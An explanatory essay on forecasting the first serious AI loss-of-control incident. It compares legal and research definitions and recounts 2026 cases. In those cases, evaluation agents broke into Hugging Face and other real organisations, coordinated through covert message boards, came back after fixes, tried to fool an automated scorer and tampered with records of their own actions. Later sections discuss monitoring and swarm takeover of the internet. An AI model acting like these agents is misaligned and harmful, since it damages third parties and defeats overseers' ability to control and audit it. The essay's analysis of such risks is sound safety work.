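# Predicting the first serious AI loss-of-control incident

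## What counts as a serious loss-of-control incident?

In an AI loss-of-control incident, an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set. Small incidents have already happened. For example, a coding system wiped a live database despite instructions to change nothing. Researchers and governments worry more about larger incidents, in which nobody can stop the system before it does great harm. The most extreme case is AI takeover, in which AI systems decide what happens in the world and people can no longer stop them. In the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry predicted dates for the first major incident.

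One of those dates comes from Curi (2026), *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, a report for the news site Axios. Curi wrote on 9 October that many industry insiders believe "a major event" will occur in the next six to twelve months. It is hard to say what would make this prediction true. Curi does not name or count the insiders, or give a probability. Elsewhere in the article, Curi writes that company planners anticipate a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack, that shuts off financial services, internet connections or even power and water. Even if the insiders meant this kind of event, an afternoon without online banking and a week without water in a large city would both seem to fit. The cause is also unclear, since the article covers both a swarm of AI agents that breaks out of a company's test environment and a criminal who finds an unexpected use for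 an available model.

The window is ambiguous. Taken literally, six to twelve months from publication runs from 9 April to 9 October 2027, so a disaster in January 2027 would come too early to count, though hardly anyone would read it that way. Other outlets also changed the claim when they repeated it. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* turned the major event into a "large-scale attack". NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* changed the "many" insiders who believe an event "will" occur to "several" who believe one "could". A year without such an event would show that the first belief was wrong, but not the second.

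### Agents, and where the harm comes from

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, over many steps. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a list of research priorities that grew out of a conference of AI scientists, adds that an agent makes plans and works with little to no human oversight. Most current agents are built around a language model, which only produces text. Software around the model runs some of that text as commands, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats. What an agent can do therefore depends heavily on what the software gives it access to. For example, an agent needs a network connection to attack a bank, and it may not have to break into the bank's systems if it already has an administrator's password.

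One way an AI agent can cause harm is through misuse, where it does what its user wants and the user wants something harmful. Curi gives the recent example of a hacker who allegedly used AI tools, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, and then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for help finding places to sell it.

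A malfunction is a plain error, such as an agent misreading a folder name and erasing the wrong disk. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate such "pure malfunctions" from misalignment, where a system pursues something its operators did not authorise. An agent that breaks into another company's servers to do better on a test would be a case of misalignment. The case people now argue about is the intrusion of OpenAI models into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which is first in the list of indications in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Stix and colleagues think pure malfunctions might occur even if researchers solved misalignment, because they are difficult to rule out in advance.

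The distinction is clear in principle but often hard to draw in practice, as the wiped database, which Stix and colleagues also cite, shows. The system made changes despite explicit instructions not to. It may be impossible to tell from the logs whether it failed to take in the instruction or took it in and put finishing the task first. It therefore seems better to leave motive out when counting incidents. A loss-of-control incident is then a dated event in which an AI system acted outside its authorised limits, whether or not anyone regained control afterwards. Under this definition, malfunctions count if they cross a limit, but misuse does not count, however large the damage.

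This matters for the insiders' claim. If a criminal uses a rented model to take down a payment network next spring, the insiders will have been right about a major event, but nobody will have learned whether AI systems are escaping their operators' control. Forecasting criminal misuse also requires evidence about how many capable criminals there are, while forecasting loss of control requires evidence about how often agents exceed their orders. Even with motive set aside, "authorised limits" are unclear when an operator grants an agent broad access and never writes down what it must not do.

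### How much control has to go

Loss of control is a state in which an AI system acts outside its limits and its operators cannot promptly stop or correct it. Writers disagree about how bad that state must be to count as loss of control. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works for their *Loss of Control Playbook*, found no common definition, and proposed three degrees instead. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control can cause great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps requiring great sacrifices. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

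Two properties are supposed to separate the degrees. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. Stix and colleagues measured both in dollars, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The top of the scale is $550 trillion. An incident that costs $1 million scores about 41. The line between Deviation and Bounded is at 62, or $1.4 billion, a figure based on a 2011 United States government risk assessment. That assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. Its threshold was only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, which would include an attack on a power grid,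 one of the things the company planners fear.

Stix and colleagues partly concede a weakness in their method. They had no separate figures for persistence and used the severity estimate for that too, so their graph in effect plots one quantity twice. An agent that quietly copies itself between servers and resists every attempt at removal, but causes almost no financial damage, can't be placed properly on it. Only 12 scenarios in the literature were concrete enough to price, and the cheapest came to $30 billion. That leaves no priced example below $1.4 billion, where one might expect the first incidents to fall.

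Other definitions fall somewhere along this range. The loosest one that Stix and colleagues quote, from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200 would arguably qualify. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". How much this covers depends largely on how strictly "reliably" is read. Stix and colleagues point out that the wiped database, and even a model that cheats on a test, could already meet this wording.

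*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, uses a stricter definition. Human oversight must fail to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and this failure must lead to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because the consequences need only be "potentially" catastrophic, the definition seems to include warning shots, which are incidents with limited harm that show how a much worse one could happen. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so there is no agreed measure of "adequately".

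In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) add a time limit to the definition. They study agents working inside the company that built them, and say that people there have lost control when they can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. A monitor that raises an alarm after 30 minutes is little use if an agent can cause that harm in five.

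The Singapore Consensus, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, sets a higher bar. It requires that advanced AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, uses the same phrase. The wiped database falls well short of this bar because control was easy to regain. The 2025 wording leaves open whether an incident counts if people regain control at ruinous cost. The 2026 edition closes that gap by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", and Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts this definition in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. Both versions make an incident hard to date, because a path to regaining control may become clear within days and the cost of recovery may be known only months later.

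Some losses of control may happen too gradually to have a date. Gruetzemacher includes slow dependence, where people rely on AI systems for so long that they lose the skills to do without them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes gradual emergence as the most likely form. A forecast of the first serious incident covers only sudden losses of control.

### What the law counts

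Legislators have set numerical thresholds for serious harm, which researchers have mostly described only in qualitative terms. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also be doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore covers misuse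 as well as loss of control.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that shape the model's output), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
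- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

The threshold for physical injury is much lower than the threshold for financial harm. One broken arm is enough if loss of control caused it, though the definitions section doesn't define loss of control. Financial harm alone must exceed $1 billion. On a plain reading, an agent that escaped, spent weeks in other companies' servers and did $900 million of damage without hurting anyone would not be a critical safety incident, unless it had also deceived its developer in the way the last item describes.

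The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception, in which developers build situations that give a model a reason to deceive. What a model does in such a test is not reportable as deception. If a developer tests a model's hacking skill and the model deceives the developer along the way, the exception does not clearly apply. It also does not apply to the other items on the list, so a reportable injury is still reportable if it happens during a test.

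Property damage is an odd measure for the event that the company planners have in mind. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a fall in share value does not count as property damage. Much of the cost of a day without banks or internet would be lost business, and a court might have to decide whether that is "damage to, or loss of, property".

New York's governor signed the state's version in December 2025, and lawmakers then replaced the text through an amendment that became law in 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident match California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, but 24 hours in both states if there is an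 imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both states keep the individual reports out of public records and will publish anonymised summaries once a year, with New York starting in 2028. A critical safety incident could therefore occur inside the insiders' window and become public only later, as part of an annual total.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so a single death is enough. It also doesn't require a loss of control, so a diagnostic program that misses a tumour could qualify.

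Definitions vary more widely outside the law. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an "AI catastrophe" as dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which is close to California's figures. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a panel of 272 experts in a study by MIT researchers used a definition of more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Those thresholds are 20,000 times California's for deaths and 100 times California's for financial losses. "Serious incident" is also ambiguous on its own. It can only mean a loss-of-control incident whose harm passes some threshold, so anyone using the term has to state the threshold.

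### The parts of a prediction

A checkable prediction needs an event, a severity, a time window and a probability. Suppose a cyclist says in April that there is a 20% chance she will get a puncture in May bad enough to make her walk home. The puncture is the event, walking home is the severity, May is the window and 20% is the probability. Without the severity, the 20% would mean little, because slow leaks are more common than blowouts. Someone also has to decide at the end of May whether it happened, which forecasters call resolution. If the cyclist judges her own forecast, she may be generous about what counts as walking home. The insiders' claim has a rough window and a vague event, but no severity or probability.

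The 20% might be based on the cyclist's past punctures. If the cyclist had such a puncture in six of the past 36 months, the *base rate*, meaning how often events of this kind have happened, is one month in six, or about 17%. The *hazard rate* is the chance that the puncture comes in the next month, given that it has not come yet. If the tyre never wears, the hazard rate stays at one in six however long the tyre has lasted, and the chance of at least one puncture in a year is 1 − (5/6)¹², or about 89%. The hazard rate rises as a tyre wears thin, so an estimate based on the old record will be too low.

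The same arithmetic can convert a forecast over a period into a monthly hazard. Someone who says an incident "will occur within twelve months" might be 60% confident or 95% confident. With a constant hazard, 60% over a year means about 7% a month, and 95% means about 22%. Two people who make the same prediction could therefore differ threefold in how likely they think an incident is next month.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a cyclist gives a 20% chance of a puncture in each of ten months and has punctures in two of them, she is well calibrated. One month is too few to judge this. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Her 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 in a month with a puncture and 0.2² = 0.04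 in a month without, an average of 0.16 over the ten months. A friend who always says 50% scores 0.25. Another friend, who inspects the road for glass and says 70% in the two bad months and 10% in the rest, averages 0.026. Forecasters can therefore improve their Brier scores by distinguishing risky months from safe ones, as well as by getting the average right.

Carlucci and colleagues put the historical rate of catastrophic loss-of-control events at zero, and gave that as one reason why quantitative risk modelling breaks down for loss of control. Forecasters can instead use the record of a group of similar cases, called a *reference class*, but their estimate will depend on which cases they choose. Setting a lower threshold for severity gives them events to count, though they then have to show that the smaller events are relevant to catastrophic ones.

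## Has the first serious incident already happened?

Incidents short of catastrophe are easy to find in 2026. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) collects 22 publicly documented cases between January 2025 and 26 September 2026 in which an agent acted, or tried to act, outside the scope its operator had approved. In 20 of them, the action had an effect outside that scope. Only one, in which an agent wiped a database, happened in a product customers were using. The others came from evaluations, internal tests and training runs, which is partly why people disagree about whether they count.

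### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The largest case is the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. It began with a test of hacking skill at OpenAI called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents work in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. They run without some of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products so that the company can measure their full capabilities. In July, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some tasks may have no solution.

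In its longer technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble back to 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. The agent tried to get onto the internet and failed, but it left a file on a server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's agents. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

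OpenAI's staff saw parts of this as it happened. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the improvised board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. In early July the agents overloaded the server, and it went down. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

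The best account of the following days is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

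Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks they could not solve. The 198 never-solved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates from these figures that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one, assuming both percentages refer to the same set of tasks.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they tried to fool it. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results might help the others. Agents targeted Hugging Face because other ExploitGym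 runs stored there might show how the scorer worked. Fooling the scorer was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version did not check how the agents had obtained the flag.

These models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which investigators can read afterwards. This reasoning shows that agents recognized the limits they were crossing. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. A few refused. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and left, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

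By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also changed a private repository, but the change never reached the live product. Outside Hugging Face, the agents used somebody's account at a storage service as a drop point and broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical postmortem, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

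It is harder to say who stopped the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent and had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. But Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had already dropped on 12 July. They attribute the drop to the end of many runs, including those of all the coordinating agents that they identified, and to the intrusion having turned up little about the scorer.

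OpenAI noticed on 19 July, only because agents had attacked its own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day, recognized the runs' link to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. They removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created. On 29 July, six days after the main shutdown of the research model's family, they found another version still running and shut it down too.

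The evidence for the agents' behaviour is stronger than the evidence for the damage. The outside investigators were unpaid and had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though they say any important redaction is disclosed in the text. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so the figures for servers and repositories depend mainly on the company's account.

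OpenAI says that its chain-of-thought monitors, which it had not switched on for these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because the company improved the monitors with hindsight during its investigation.

### Break-ins during other tests

The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation. The models were looking for a flag in a fictional network. Their prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security-testing company that provided it.

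In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, before the registry's security system removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

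Nobody at Anthropic interrupted any of these runs. Staff found them in the logs in July, though the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two victims they could reach had noticed anything.

Anthropic at first judged the cases to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (the harness is the software around the model). It believed the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic retracted much of this in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

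The reruns also cast doubt on the one encouraging case, because the research model that had stopped on its own kept attacking in most of them. Its good behaviour may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did better than its record suggests, since it attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The September review also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by Bouke, the model had "attempted to abort the task using a command", but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. The model then tried to give up seven more times. It is odd to describe this as an agent escaping its operators, since their setup kept it going.

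Models from other companies also escaped during Irregular's tests. According to Bouke, who rates the evidence as medium quality, Google's Gemini made three intrusions in May and stopped each time after identifying the target as real. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations. ComplexDiscovery notes that this OpenAI case is separate from the Hugging Face incident.

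There may have been one incident if one counts the underlying fault, but there were at least nine if one counts break-ins: four by Claude models, three by Gemini and one each by the models from Meta and OpenAI. Irregular maintains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue in a single test scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic, however, wrote that each of its first three cases involved a different fictional scenario. The Record pointed out that Irregular has not given a total.

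The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a case from its own hacking tests in July. Agents acted against real people and organisations after a faulty prompt made their task appear unsolvable. According to ComplexDiscovery, the institute said that the attempts failed, that it found no real-world harm and that no model escaped its sandbox. Bouke still records an effect outside the approved scope, which is consistent with the institute's account if an action reached someone outside the test but achieved nothing.

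The facts are least settled in the Australian case. An OpenAI agent under evaluation reached a government statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI detected this on 11 August, and it became public on 24 September. Some people alleged that the agent had hacked a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Bouke mentions only the statistics portal, and cites a 25 September news report with a headline about growing doubts over the Medicare allegation. If the agent only looked around a statistics site, the incident was minor, but access to medical claims would probably make it the worst privacy breach in this group.

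### Five tests

The table compares these incidents on five questions that come up in most arguments about them. "Unnoticed" means the agent kept operating outside its limits without its developer knowing.

| Incident | Unauthorised action | Real third party harmed | Outside a test | Control lost for a time | Known harm above a legal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | Yes | Yes: credentials, data and code taken | No | Yes, on most readings | No |
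| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, but the prompt set no scope | Yes: user data copied, records deleted | No | Unnoticed | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes, but the prompt set no scope | Yes: malicious code ran on 15 systems | No | Unnoticed | No |
| Anthropic research model | Yes, but the prompt set no scope | Yes: one application compromised | No | Unnoticed, but it stopped itself | No |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, but the prompt set no scope | Yes: third-party systems entered | No | Unnoticed; its abort command failed | No |
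| Gemini | Yes | Three intrusions, damage unclear | No | No: it stopped itself | No |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Yes | Yes: outside organisation compromised | No | Unclear | No |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | Yes | None found | No | No | No |
| OpenAI agent, Australian portal | Yes | Disputed | No | Unnoticed for 54 days | No |

The Claude entries under "unauthorised action" need the qualification because the owners of the systems had not agreed to an attack, but Anthropic had told its models to break in and find a flag. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits, although telling a model that it has no internet access implies a limit.

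Every incident in the table happened during a test. This matters less to the victims than it does for forecasting. Hugging Face's servers were in ordinary use, and nobody there had agreed to take part. But developers remove safeguards for these tests and instruct the agents to carry out attacks, so the same models may behave much better with customers. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100, again by its own measurement.

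Training runs are hard to classify because they are neither tests nor products. Bouke lists agents in training that turned a public wiki into a message board and others that posted user images to public hosting sites.

Whether OpenAI lost control depends on whether being unaware of a problem counts as losing control. OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs on the day they understood the alert. On 27 June they could have stopped an earlier run but decided not to. One could therefore argue that they were able to stop the agents throughout but failed to do so.

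It seems more reasonable to say that OpenAI lost control for about 11 days, from 8 to 19 July. It had already tried to fix the problem, but the agents found a way around the fix within days. Being able to shut agents down also does little to protect the victim if nobody knows that they need to be shut down. Under Carlucci and colleagues' definition, which depends on whether people can halt an agent in time to prevent serious harm, OpenAI was six days too late, provided that the harm to Hugging Face was serious.

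No known harm comes near the thresholds in California's SB 53. But the law's reporting rule for models that deceive their developer to subvert monitoring doesn't require any harm. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had succeeded in some of this tampering, always on a small scale.

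In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they were trying to trick the automated scorer, not human overseers. Lawyers could dispute whether a scorer is a form of monitoring. ExploitGym measures hacking, so the exception for tests of deception may not apply. The intrusion may therefore be a "critical safety incident" under California law, even though nobody was hurt.

The answer varies widely under the other definitions. All nine incidents fit the loose Hawley–Blumenthal wording, if we accept that the Claude prompts implied a limit. None fits the Singapore Consensus definition, because there was always a clear path to regaining control. On the dollar scale of Stix and colleagues, a hypothetical $100 million clean-up bill for Hugging Face would score 54, well below the 62 at which Bounded loss of control begins. That scale probably understates the Hugging Face case, because the case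 stands out for how often the agents came back.

### A line crossed, a warning shot or a bad setup

The strongest claim comes from Gardels, who argues in the Noema magazine article *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the Hugging Face episode turned a theoretical worry into a real one. He relies on Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who describes a "loss-of-control transition" after which people no longer have a say in what happens.

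Russell's own words are more careful than the headline. He says most people he talks to think we have passed an earlier transition, the point at which the time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. That claim depends on two future dates, so a break-in that ended within days can make it somewhat more plausible but can't establish it. Gardels also reports that an AI company's chief executive told Russell that governments will step in only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. On that view, the decisive event hasn't happened yet.

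OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot", and Bouke reports that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI treated it as an early warning of loss of human control. The panel wanted AI companies to report incidents as aviation and medicine already do. "Warning shot" fits, since the harm was limited and it is easy to imagine the same swarm inside a hospital network or a bank. But the agents had plainly acted outside their authorised limits, which is enough to make the event a loss-of-control incident as well as a warning of something worse. OpenAI nevertheless writes that it shows "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", as though none had yet occurred.

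Others see these incidents as ordinary security failures. Irregular told Semafor that the Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI cases in its tests did not amount to a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, told PBS that the task is increasingly to govern what authority an AI has, which actions need approval and how to keep it within scope. There is good evidence for this view. An open connection out of a supposedly closed environment played a part in 19 of Bouke's 22 cases, and Anthropic believes that none of its four would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

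A security gap doesn't explain why an agent exploits it and keeps going, though. Gemini and Opus 4.7 both reached real companies through faults in Irregular's tests. Gemini stopped when it recognised that the companies were real, and Opus 4.7 carried on. The comparison is rough because the targets differed and there were only a few runs, but the setup alone can't account for the difference. The explanation is weaker still for Hugging Face, where the agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about. Better security might have stopped them, but people would still want to know why the agents tried to break in.

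More evidence could settle some of these disagreements, such as whether the Australian agent reached Medicare and whether Mythos 5 really mistook the internet for a simulation. Anthropic changed its mind on the second question after running experiments. METR has agreed to investigate the Claude incidents independently, and its findings may change the account again. OpenAI and the outside investigators also differ somewhat about motive. OpenAI says a primary driver of the intrusion was looking up solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how to trick the scorer. The difference matters because an agent that works to defeat the checks on its behaviour is more worrying than one that copies answers.

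The disagreement over whether the first serious loss-of-control incident has already happened is mostly about definitions. Gardels and OpenAI could agree from the logs on what happened each hour and still disagree about whether to call it loss of control. Whether it was serious also depends on the definition. Stealing credentials and code from a company that many AI developers rely on is serious by the ordinary standards of computer security, but it falls far below a threshold of a billion dollars.

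In October, Curi reported that insiders expected "a major event" within six to twelve months. They already knew about the Hugging Face break-in, so they presumably didn't mean another one of that size. They seem to have meant something worse than anything in the table, with harm that people outside the industry would feel.

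## How do company executives arrive at six to twelve months?

The range of six to twelve months predates Curi's report. Four weeks earlier, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on AI companies to slow down. He wrote that in "6–12 months" a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and a persistent one survives attempts to remove it. Damage of $200 billion would be 200 times the financial threshold in California's SB 53 and would score about 77 on the dollar scale of Stix and colleagues, well inside Bounded loss of control.

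### From Hugging Face to the whole internet

Unlike the insiders in Curi's report, Amodei explains his reasoning. He starts from the July intrusion into Hugging Face, which he accepts hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he thinks a more capable swarm with "a similar level of misalignment" could have caused a catastrophe.

He then adds that capability growth began accelerating around the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. So he assumes that the agents will keep behaving the same way but become more skilled, and asks when that combination becomes dangerous.

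It is not clear how Amodei gets from there to a number of months. The passage gives no estimate of how capable the July swarm was, how capable a swarm would have to be to take over the internet, or how quickly the gap is closing. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, also noted the lack of specifics, and thought that Amodei was extrapolating from METR and Redwood Research's work on the Hugging Face case. That work describes what one swarm did in about a week, which can support the claim about behaviour but is not enough to establish a rate of growth. The six to twelve months therefore look like an expert's judgement rather than a calculation.

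The assumption that misalignment stays the same is also doubtful. Companies change how they train models after an incident like this one, so the next swarm may behave better. But a more skilled swarm could be more dangerous even with the same inclinations. The July agents tried to fool an automated scorer, and better agents with the same aim would presumably succeed more often and be harder to catch.

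In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with a set probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. The September passage is therefore best read as a warning about what could happen if companies keep raising capabilities without fixing the behaviour, a condition he wants to prevent. By November, outside evaluators had started work inside Anthropic, the first step in his plan. If the whole plan succeeded, the dangerous swarm might never exist, and nobody could tell whether his date had been right.

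He also gives no probability. He calls the scenario "my worry" and says that a swarm "could be capable" of it, which he could have written whether he thought the chance was 5% or 60%.

### What has to happen after the capability exists

Amodei's six to twelve months is an estimate of when AI will be capable of a takeover. The headline of Franzen (2026), *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, omits the word "capable", so the estimate seems to apply to the takeover itself. AI could have the capability for months before a takeover happened.

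Even if a model with the necessary skill existed in the spring of 2027, a takeover would need several more things to happen:

- someone runs many copies of the model together, in conditions where they still misbehave;
- the agents get onto the open internet;
- nobody notices and stops them in time;
- the agents keep access to enough computing power to continue;
- they break into defended systems on a huge scale, faster than the owners can repair them.

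If each of these steps had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 3%. At 80% each, it would be 33%. Nobody knows the real figures, so people who disagree slightly about each step can disagree greatly about the result. The steps are also connected. A company that is careless about isolating its tests is probably careless about monitoring them, and a more skilled model would make several of the steps easier at once. Developers also run many tests, and the sequence has to succeed only once.

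Monitoring has improved since July. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), when OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor raises an alarm, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would probably have been fast enough for the July break-in, which took hours, but it may not be for a more capable swarm. Such a system also protects only against agents at companies that have one and keep it switched on during tests.

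One of the sceptics' main objections concerns computing power. An ordinary botnet runs on the devices it hijacks and costs its owner little. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that an AI swarm also needs models and the computers to run them. A company can cut off agents that use its commercial models, while attackers who use freely available models still have to pay for computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says that the best current models need massive data centres and that few places in the world could host them. He would worry more if there were evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems.

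Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. He replies in the same article that an AI system might rent computers from a cloud provider or use other people's without their knowledge. Its developer could then no longer unplug it.

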